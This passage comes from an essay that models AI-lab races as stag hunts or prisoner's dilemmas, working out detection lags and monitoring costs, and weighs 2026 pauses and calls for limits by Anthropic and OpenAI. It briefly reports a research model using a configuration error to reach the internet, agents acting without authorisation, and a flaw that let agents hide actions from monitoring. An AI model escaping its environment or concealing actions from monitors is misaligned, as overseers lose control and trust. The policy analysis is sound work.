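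| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.43 | Deadlock | Racing is stable, permanent pacing is not |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.34 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.31 | Stag hunt | Pacing is stable, always racing is not |

R equals P at a hazard of 0.5 and T at a hazard of 1, so the classes have the same boundaries as Fudenberg and Koh's three regions, but the stable outcomes differ in the last two rows. If the firms can respond to each other, pacing becomes possible in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma.

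"Stable" in the last column means a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. There, each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy from any position they might reach. Fudenberg and Koh also consider *subgame-perfect* equilibria, in which each firm's speed can depend on everything that has happened so far. Their claims are not equally strong under the two definitions.

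**Low hazard.** When the effective hazard is below 0.5, joint racing is worth more than joint pacing. A firm that races from a tie stays level or ahead whatever its rival does, so it earns at least as much as in a joint race and faces the same danger. Either firm would therefore abandon permanent pacing, which rules it out under both definitions. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that joint racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome if the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²) / (α − β). That threshold is 5 here, so the proof doesn't cover a discount rate of 3.

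At intermediate hazard, from 0.5 to 1, always racing and a strategy that leads to pacing are both equilibria. The rival sees any change of speed immediately, so a firm that cheats never gets the round of the temptation payoff, T, that it would get in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the rival responds by racing forever, as under grim trigger, a firm only has to compare joint pacing with joint racing, and the size of T doesn't matter.

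Patient firms may be able to earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh construct a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both firms do so if the discount rate plus the hazard is less than α. For example, a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6 would satisfy this condition with α at 2. But each turn takes a firm past the safety threshold, so taking turns is less safe than pacing.

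**High hazard.** Above 1, the pacing strategy is still a Markov perfect equilibrium, but always racing is not, because a firm that was ahead would do better to slow down. If the leader is on the safety threshold and its rival is behind, slowing to the threshold's speed removes the danger until the rival catches up, which is worth the smaller lead.

A firm that is level with a racing rival can't do this. If it slows down, the rival moves ahead of the threshold anyway, and the firm faces the same danger with less profit. Joint racing from a tie can therefore still be a *Nash* equilibrium, which requires only that neither firm gain by departing alone from the path both are on. Fudenberg and Koh find such an equilibrium at every level of hazard in their version with a detection lag. So high risk doesn't guarantee restraint between two equal firms that expect each other to race. This is also why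 the last row of the table is a stag hunt and not harmony.

### Where the firms start

Pacing also depends on how far capability has already moved past the safety threshold. To return to safety, both firms would have to pause until the threshold caught up, earning less and still facing the hazard in the meantime. Two tied firms prefer this to racing only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, or about 0.19 at a hazard of 1.2. If the wait would be longer, tied firms following Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy race. Firms can therefore end up racing even at a very dangerous frontier if they wait too long before trying to slow down.

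A leader's decision to slow down depends on what its rival will do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader is on the threshold, and its rival is 0.1 behind. Against a rival that always races, the leader gets 0.345 times its current profit per unit of time if it keeps racing, and 0.340 times if it paces until the rival catches up and then has to race.

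If the rival instead joins the leader in pacing once they are level, the same formulas give the leader 0.370. Slowing down is worth trying if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival will join. A temporary pause by the leader, like the one Irving proposes, can therefore be a good bet even if the rival probably won't join. The leader loses its head start by pausing, but it can still race again afterward.

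### The longest detection lag that pacing survives

So far, each firm has known its rival's capability at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm deploys each new system a fixed time after developing it, and that its rival learns of the system only at deployment. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore build a lead before its rival responds.

The lag is L, and α stays at 2, β at 1, g at 0.5 and the discount rate at 3. The rival paces until it detects the cheating, then races forever.

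1. Before the rival finds out, the cheating firm's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After subtracting the discount rate and the hazard h, its value shrinks at 1.5 + h.
2. After the rival finds out, both race. Profit grows at 2 − 1 = 1, so its value shrinks at 2 + h.
3. Adding the two periods gives a total payoff from cheating of (1 − e^(−(1.5 + h)L)) / (1.5 + h) + e^(−(1.5 + h)L) / (2 + h).
4. Pacing forever is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.4. The longest lag that pacing survives is the one that makes cheating worth exactly 0.4.

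At a hazard of 0.9, the payoff from cheating is 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L). This equals 0.4 when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, so L is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the same calculation gives an L of about 0.09.

| Hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The lag matters because the cheating firm keeps the lead it builds before the rival finds out. That lead is (1 − g)L, or about 0.30 for a lag of 0.61. Both firms race at the same speed from then on, so the lead never closes, and the cheating firm earns about 36% more at every later date than it would if they were level.

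Embedded evaluators, who shorten this lag, therefore matter only at intermediate hazards. Below a hazard of 0.5, even immediate reporting would not help, because both firms prefer to race. At 1 or above, pacing is an equilibrium even without reporting. Reporting matters most just above 0.5, where even a short delay makes cheating worthwhile.

These results concern Nash equilibria, which can include threats that a firm would not want to carry out. Here, a firm can believably threaten to race if it finds out that its rival is racing, because at hazards below 1 racing is its best choice whatever the rival is secretly doing. The formula also requires the hazard to stay below 1 however far capability moves ahead of safety, so it doesn't apply to a hazard that keeps growing with that gap, even if the effective hazard is 0.9.

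It is hard to convert 0.61 into months. If the unit of time is a year, the two lags are about seven months and one month. But a discount rate of 3 then means that profit a year from now counts for only 5% as much as profit today. If a firm discounts at a more ordinary 10% a year, the unit is 30 years and the lags become about 18 years and two and a half years. Joint racing then raises profits by only about 3% a year, which is much too slow for the AI industry.

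The model can't combine fast growth with patient firms. Its discount rate has to exceed α − β, or the profits from racing would add up to infinity. If joint racing doubles profits every year, a dollar of profit next year has to be worth less than 50 cents today. The calculation is therefore better evidence of how the tolerable detection lag changes with the hazard than of how many months of lag two real companies could tolerate.

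The real limit may also be shorter, because the model gives secret and public development the same top speed. A company that uses a hidden system to do its own research could build a bigger lead before its rival found out.

### How long a mutual pause can last

In Fudenberg and Koh's model with exponential profits, a detection lag that is short enough today stays short enough, because the maximum speed of development never changes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a pause in which the countries keep adding computers. The maximum speed of a secret project then rises every month, even though neither country's AI improves.

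The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so it slows down as it gets closer. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the leader's discoveries provide 81% of the follower's progress at first, and the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, so the leader can pause alone for up to a year without being overtaken.

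The next table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world. That chance depends heavily on whether the danger ends when one country reaches the model's most advanced level of AI, for example because that country can then stop the other's project. If the danger continues, the follower goes on to develop its own dangerous systems.

| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries continue to the end |
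|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk in the first column, hardly better than the leader's pause alone. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. In the second column, a pause of either kind does much less, since the follower's systems are still dangerous when it finishes. If the follower's own safety research were as productive as the leader's, the risk after a 12-month pause by the leader would fall from 94% to 62%. The inputs come from an AI Futures Project scenario and are not estimates, so the differences between the rows and columns are more informative than the percentages.

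Gan assumes that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, with R at 2.5, T at 3.2, P at 1 and S at 0.6. The countries can pay for monitoring that may reveal a secret project before it catches up. If monitoring reveals the project, the other country restarts its own development and both end up with P. If the project succeeds first, the cheater gets T.

A developer gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being found out in time is at least (T − R) / (T − P). The same fraction was the minimum weight on the next round under grim trigger, because the punishment in both cases is a return to mutual racing. Here it is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. At that chance of detection, a cheater would still succeed about two times in three, which a government that feared a decisive defeat might find unacceptable.

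The time available to catch a cheater shrinks during the pause. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. Keeping the same chance of discovery therefore requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Each country will pay at most R − P, or 1.5, because beyond that it would be better off racing. At Gan's assumed cost, the required monitoring reaches this limit when the available time falls to 6.9 months, in month 18.9. After that, the countries can no longer sustain the pause voluntarily.

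| Change | Last month in which the pause can be sustained |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Two months needed to restart development | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research during the pause | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |

Restraint of this kind is self-enforcing, because the inspectors only report and both countries agree to pay them. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium.

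Being overtaken may matter less than the game assumes. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, which waits the full 36 months before restarting. The leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use it against its rival before the race ends.

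The model is about states, but its results for similar rivals come closer to describing two leading AI companies. A follower six months behind with as many computers as the leader catches up in 4.4 months rather than 12, so at the assumed monitoring cost the pause can't be sustained even at the start. If the two are equal, a cheater is ahead immediately, and the result depends on how big a lead is decisive. The pause is never sustainable if a six-month lead is enough, but it can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is needed. Two equal companies might therefore need cheaper monitoring than two unequal states, although companies can also see more of what the other is selling.

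### What greater danger does to restraint

Whether a greater danger makes restraint more likely depends on which of the three models is used. The models differ mainly in what a rival can do after the first move.

| Model | Can the rival respond to the first move? | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No, the first deployment ends the contest | None on the decision to go first |
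| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, at once or after a lag | Favours pacing |
| Gan | Yes, if it finds out in time | Can help or hurt |

Gan's result is mixed because danger affects both the value of the pause and the leader's threat to restart, which protects the pause. At the start of the scenario, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, restarting after the rival cheats recovers 0.4 in expected control over the outcome but adds 0.6 in development costs. The leader would rather keep waiting, so S exceeds P, as in chicken, and the follower has no reason to fear a response.

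Safety research during the pause gradually makes a restart less dangerous. With the scenario's own risks, the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the countries can sustain a pause from then until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause is worth so little that the countries become unwilling to pay for monitoring almost immediately.

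In Fudenberg and Koh's model, retaliation doesn't have this problem at intermediate hazards, because a firm that has fallen behind can't reduce the danger by staying slow. But a developer whose own restart would add to the danger may decide not to race in return, even if it quickly discovers that its rival is racing.

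## Do the incentives of real developers fit these classes

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each stopped some of their own work for safety reasons and asked for limits on the whole industry. No outsider knows how their executives rank the four outcomes. But each class of game predicts different behaviour, so the companies' actions can be evidence for or against each class.

| Ranking | While the rival races | Once the rival has clearly stopped | If offered binding joint limits |
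|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Holds back | Holds back | Accepts |
| Stag hunt | Races | Holds back | Accepts |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | Accepts |
| Chicken | Holds back | Races | Accepts |
| Deadlock | Races | Races | Refuses |

A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma differ only in a developer's best response to a rival that holds back, which is to hold back too in the first and to race in the second. Telling them apart therefore takes a case in which one company had clearly stopped and the other knew it. Even then, only racing would be decisive, because it would rule out a stag hunt. Waiting would fit either game, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma may also wait if it fears retaliation in later rounds.

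Most of the pauses of 2026 are also hard to classify as restraint, because they may have served the companies' own commercial interests.

### What the companies stopped

On 7 August, OpenAI paused some work on its then-unreleased model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times an AI developer publicly held back a model over security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cover OpenAI's two later, wider pauses. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) and UA.News describe Anthropic's measures.

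| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training continued; the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |
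| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models continued |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to research more capable ones | 14 days per model | Safety research with the new model may continue |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success.

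OpenAI seems to have paused largely to fix security problems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra underscored the growing risks. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Agents that break into other people's computers expose their developer to lawsuits and drive away customers, so a company that cared only about profit might have stopped for the same 11 days.

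OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Help Net Security also reports significant costs and delays from the August measures, including monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. These costs don't show that OpenAI was holding back, because a company can accept heavy costs in its own interest, as a carmaker does when it recalls a faulty model.

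Anthropic's delay is a better candidate, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the trained numbers that a thief could copy). The security aim is partly commercial, since any company would want to protect its most valuable asset. The alignment aim is less so, and Rojas reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and other projects.

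The delay also slows progress very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. A developer in any of the five classes could accept losing three days, so we can infer little from the delay about Anthropic's ranking. By comparison, a company in the earlier example had to sacrifice about 30% of the value of winning safely to prove that it was cautious.

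The harmony ranking fits these events poorly. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If he thought waiting was best whatever others did, Anthropic could take that time alone. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

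He does add that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI has said that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Both companies are in effect promising to hold back unconditionally if the danger becomes great enough. The record of such promises is not encouraging. According to *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would call for caution, then moved them as competition grew. Competition is not a good reason to move a threshold, though learning that a danger was smaller than the company had feared can be.

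### Two weeks alone, two or three months by law

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with a longer wait than Anthropic's 14 days. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it.

Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. A 14-day wait over the same period would postpone it by about two weeks. Both estimates are medians from wide ranges. They suggest that Anthropic will accept a delay of about two weeks whatever its rivals do, but wants everyone bound before it accepts one of two months.

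A developer can rank the outcomes differently for a short wait and a long one. With a two-week wait, Anthropic acts as though holding back alone is at least as good as racing. With a wait of two or three months, it acts as though holding back alone is worse than racing (P > S), while holding back together is better than racing together (R > P). Both inequalities hold in a stag hunt and in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison between the two waits would be weaker evidence if Amodei chose 14 days only as a trial, and UA.News reports that he expects the period may grow.

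### Calls for joint limits

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and said that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

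The signatories wanted the means to slow down but disagreed about whether and how to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports several of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a plan is better than panic in a crisis. Signing is only weak evidence against a deadlock, in which developers prefer racing together to waiting together. Someone with Sawyer's view might have that preference today and still want the means to slow down in case it changes.

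Amodei's September essay was more specific, committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Amodei said no company could take the next two steps alone. These were limits on progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the plan the right path. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed it, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk was agreeing to delayed releases rather than the slower development Amodei wanted.

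Altman's promise on evaluators is the clearest case of one company matching another. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says neither company is giving the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying. They have fallen short even though keeping this promise requires a much smaller sacrifice than matching a year's delay would.

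In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. This reluctance fits a stag hunt at least as well, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would race even if it were assured that the other would hold back. The fear of being exploited shows that S is low, but not whether T exceeds R.

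Amodei's demand for legislation doesn't settle the question either. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma wants a law because it can't trust itself or its rival to wait. A developer with stag hunt preferences also wants one if it thinks some other company will always race.

OpenAI's essay of 30 November, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, also focuses on what a company loses by waiting alone. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes the essay's argument that shared standards are needed so that more cautious companies are not put at a disadvantage. OpenAI also says it prefers an industry in which many companies can succeed to a race with one winner. If it expects coming second to be nearly as good as winning, it has less reason to race against a rival that waits, and R may exceed T. But OpenAI was describing the industry it would like, which may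 not be the one it expects.

The two companies differ on enforcement. Amodei wants an agency with the power to block dangerous models, while UA.News notes that OpenAI specifies neither the government's role nor the consequences for a company that breaks the rules. OpenAI would base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Two companies that wanted a joint limit could therefore still disagree about whether either had reached it.

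The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a developer in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma would keep releasing models until its rivals were bound too. But their conduct therefore cannot confirm that they would accept the limits they ask for.

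### Money, publicity and the cartel objection

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which gave them another reason to talk about safety, since warning that a product is too powerful can advertise its power. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was marketing for Anthropic's share offering, but he prefers to take the essay at face value.

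However, Martin reports that Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own offering, which is an expensive way to advertise. Anthropic announced its training delay only after it had raised $81.3 billion, so the announcement cannot have increased that sum, and the buyers could not have taken it into account.

Share prices are weak evidence of these incentives. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after the September essay, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet listed. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay. A broker recommended them that day and they also joined an MSCI index, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Investors may also have expected the delay to end on time. Yahoo Finance, cited by UA.News, warned that a pause extending past January could start to affect the business in the second half of 2027.

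A joint slowdown could even be profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown suits the laboratories because each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and slower spending would make it easier for investors to see a path to profit. On this account, R exceeds P even if AI is perfectly safe. The payoffs of 10, 14, 4 and 8 in the original release example could describe two companies with no safety problem, if racing together added 2 to each company's training costs. Firms in a *cartel*, an agreement among competitors to restrain competition, are usually in the same position, since each wants the agreement but is tempted to break it.

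The cartel objection therefore offers a rival explanation for the behaviour that a prisoner's dilemma predicts, in which developers call for joint limits but none pauses alone for long. The terms that Amodei proposes are some evidence against that explanation. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance should not protect a company from liability. Firms that only wanted to relax competition would be unlikely to ask for either.

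Expensive rules can still keep smaller competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Critics gained another argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, and lose influence when the public takes an interest. Amodei says his rules should cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he has not said where the line would be, so it is too early to tell who is right.

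The absence of an agreement is also poor evidence of deadlock, because companies that would accept one may face legal obstacles. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

If a company delays because it fears liability for an accident, the delay may be genuine, but it is not self-enforcing and would end if a new law shielded the company from such claims.

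### Third developers and open-weight models

Two companies that wait together also have to consider other developers. Alberto thinks the others will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but Martin counts Google and xAI among the top four. Meta may be another exception. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration, although Meta AI's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

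A third developer that always races can change the game even if it takes no customers. In the earlier stag hunt, the chance of an accident that lowers each developer's payoff by 60 was zero if neither raced, 10% if one did and 15% if both did. Suppose a third developer is already racing, and that the chance is 17.5% when all three race.

| | R | T | S | P | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 10 | 8 | −2 | −1 | Stag hunt |
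| A third always races | 4 | 5 | −5 | −2.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With two developers, breaking mutual restraint raises the risk from zero to 10%, an expected loss of 6, which outweighs the commercial gain of 4. With a third already racing, it raises the risk only from 10% to 15%, an expected loss of 3. Either of the first two would now gain by racing while the other holds back, even though neither has become greedier or less worried about accidents. If each further racer added the full 10 percentage points, R would still exceed T, so the result depends on whether one careless developer is nearly as dangerous as several.

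Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Customers of two waiting companies could switch to such an open-weight model, which would lower R. An open model that nearly matched the best private one would also lower T, because a company that released early would have less to sell that customers couldn't get elsewhere. Which effect is larger depends on how close open models are to the best private one. UA.News points out that whether developers of open models have to comply with Amodei's proposal will depend on a line the proposal leaves unspecified.

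Suppliers also have a stake in whether developers hold back. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry should slow down. Nvidia sells the equipment on which developers train their models, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders. The table has no row for Nvidia because it is not choosing whether to release a model, but it gains from each additional developer that stays in the race.

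### Governments, employees and the length of a lead

Government pressure can push the payoffs in either direction. President Trump rejected a slowdown and, according to Alberto, said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. If China won't wait, R is lower for both American companies, as it would be if any third developer kept going. Martin adds that AI investment may account for as much as 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a slowdown would also affect people who have no stake in either company.

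But the American government was also considering ways to restrain developers. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared a lull at the frontier to a Formula 1 race behind a safety car, when nobody may overtake. Siegler acknowledged that AI companies had no formal agreement, but pointed to a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release. Drivers obey the safety car rule because officials will punish them if they don't. If companies slowed because they expected the government to vet their models, the lull was not self-enforcing. It may not even have been restraint, since OpenAI was busy repairing its systems.

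Expected laws can have a similar effect before they pass. Lotz wrote at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that expects strict rules next year gains less by racing this year, and may prefer to help write the rules.

The disagreements among the July signatories also complicate the first step of the analysis, deciding whose payoffs go into the table, because a company may not have a single ranking of outcomes. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, echoed the warning but stayed.

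Employees can also change the payoffs by choosing where to work. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If careful companies attract better staff, a company that holds back alone loses less, so S rises without an outside enforcer. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz suspects some candidates praise these practices to fit in. If so, rivals might overestimate how much restraint helps with recruiting.

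How long two companies can ignore other developers depends on how far ahead they are. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an international agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Mowshowitz believes the American lead is larger than Amodei implies. The size of the lead hardly matters for a six-week delay, and a two-player table is a fair description of that case. But it could determine whether R exceeds P over the extra year or two that Amodei would like.

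### Models inside the companies

Much of the race is invisible to customers, because a company that delays its next model still has powerful systems working on research. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, it also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the basis of two major security standards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that a month earlier Claude Mythos 5 had designed quantum circuits, using automated feedback to improve each attempt with no human input between rounds.

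Anyone who looks only at release dates can therefore mistake private racing for restraint. If a company withholds a model from the public but uses it to build the next one, as Musk's reply would allow, S rises and T falls, as in the earlier example of continued internal use. A rival that saw no new product might also wrongly conclude that the company had stopped. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers this private use, so it is more relevant to the race than its length suggests.

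Rivals may also learn late that a pause is over. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. A competitor that relied on public statements could have believed for 22 days, twice the length of the pause, that OpenAI was still waiting. Real competitors presumably hear rumours sooner, but this kind of detection lag makes a secret restart attractive.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag if the companies' own records are reliable. In a pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents inside OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. A company that can't be sure what its own systems are doing will struggle to assure a competitor that those systems have stopped.

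### Which rankings remain plausible

Deadlock now looks unlikely for the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for a moderate slowdown. They have repeatedly asked for joint limits, and Amodei has proposed terms that would be expensive for his own company. Some doubt remains, because they risk little by asking for a law when the president has already refused to slow down. The requests will be better evidence if the companies still support them when Congress is close to granting them. Musk's expectation that research will not slow and Meta's acceleration are both compatible with deadlock, but a developer in a stag hunt would also accelerate if it expected its rivals to race.

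Harmony is unlikely for any pause long enough to matter, because neither company has stopped on its own for a year and both emphasise what they lose when others keep going. It remains plausible for small steps such as a two-week wait. Chicken is harder to judge. OpenAI did stop work while its rivals continued, as a developer with Chicken payoffs might, but the need for repairs is enough to explain those pauses.

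The companies' words and actions fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, and the two companies may rank the outcomes differently. One might hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, while the other would take advantage of that restraint. Neither has had to choose whether to continue during a long, verified pause by the other, which would reveal its ranking.

January 2027 may bring a partial test, because Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security. If OpenAI sped up in response to a long extension that it believed was real, a stag hunt ranking would become less plausible for OpenAI. If OpenAI slowed down too, it might have that ranking or might fear what Anthropic would do later. But if the extension set Anthropic back by only a few more days, OpenAI would have little reason to change its plans.
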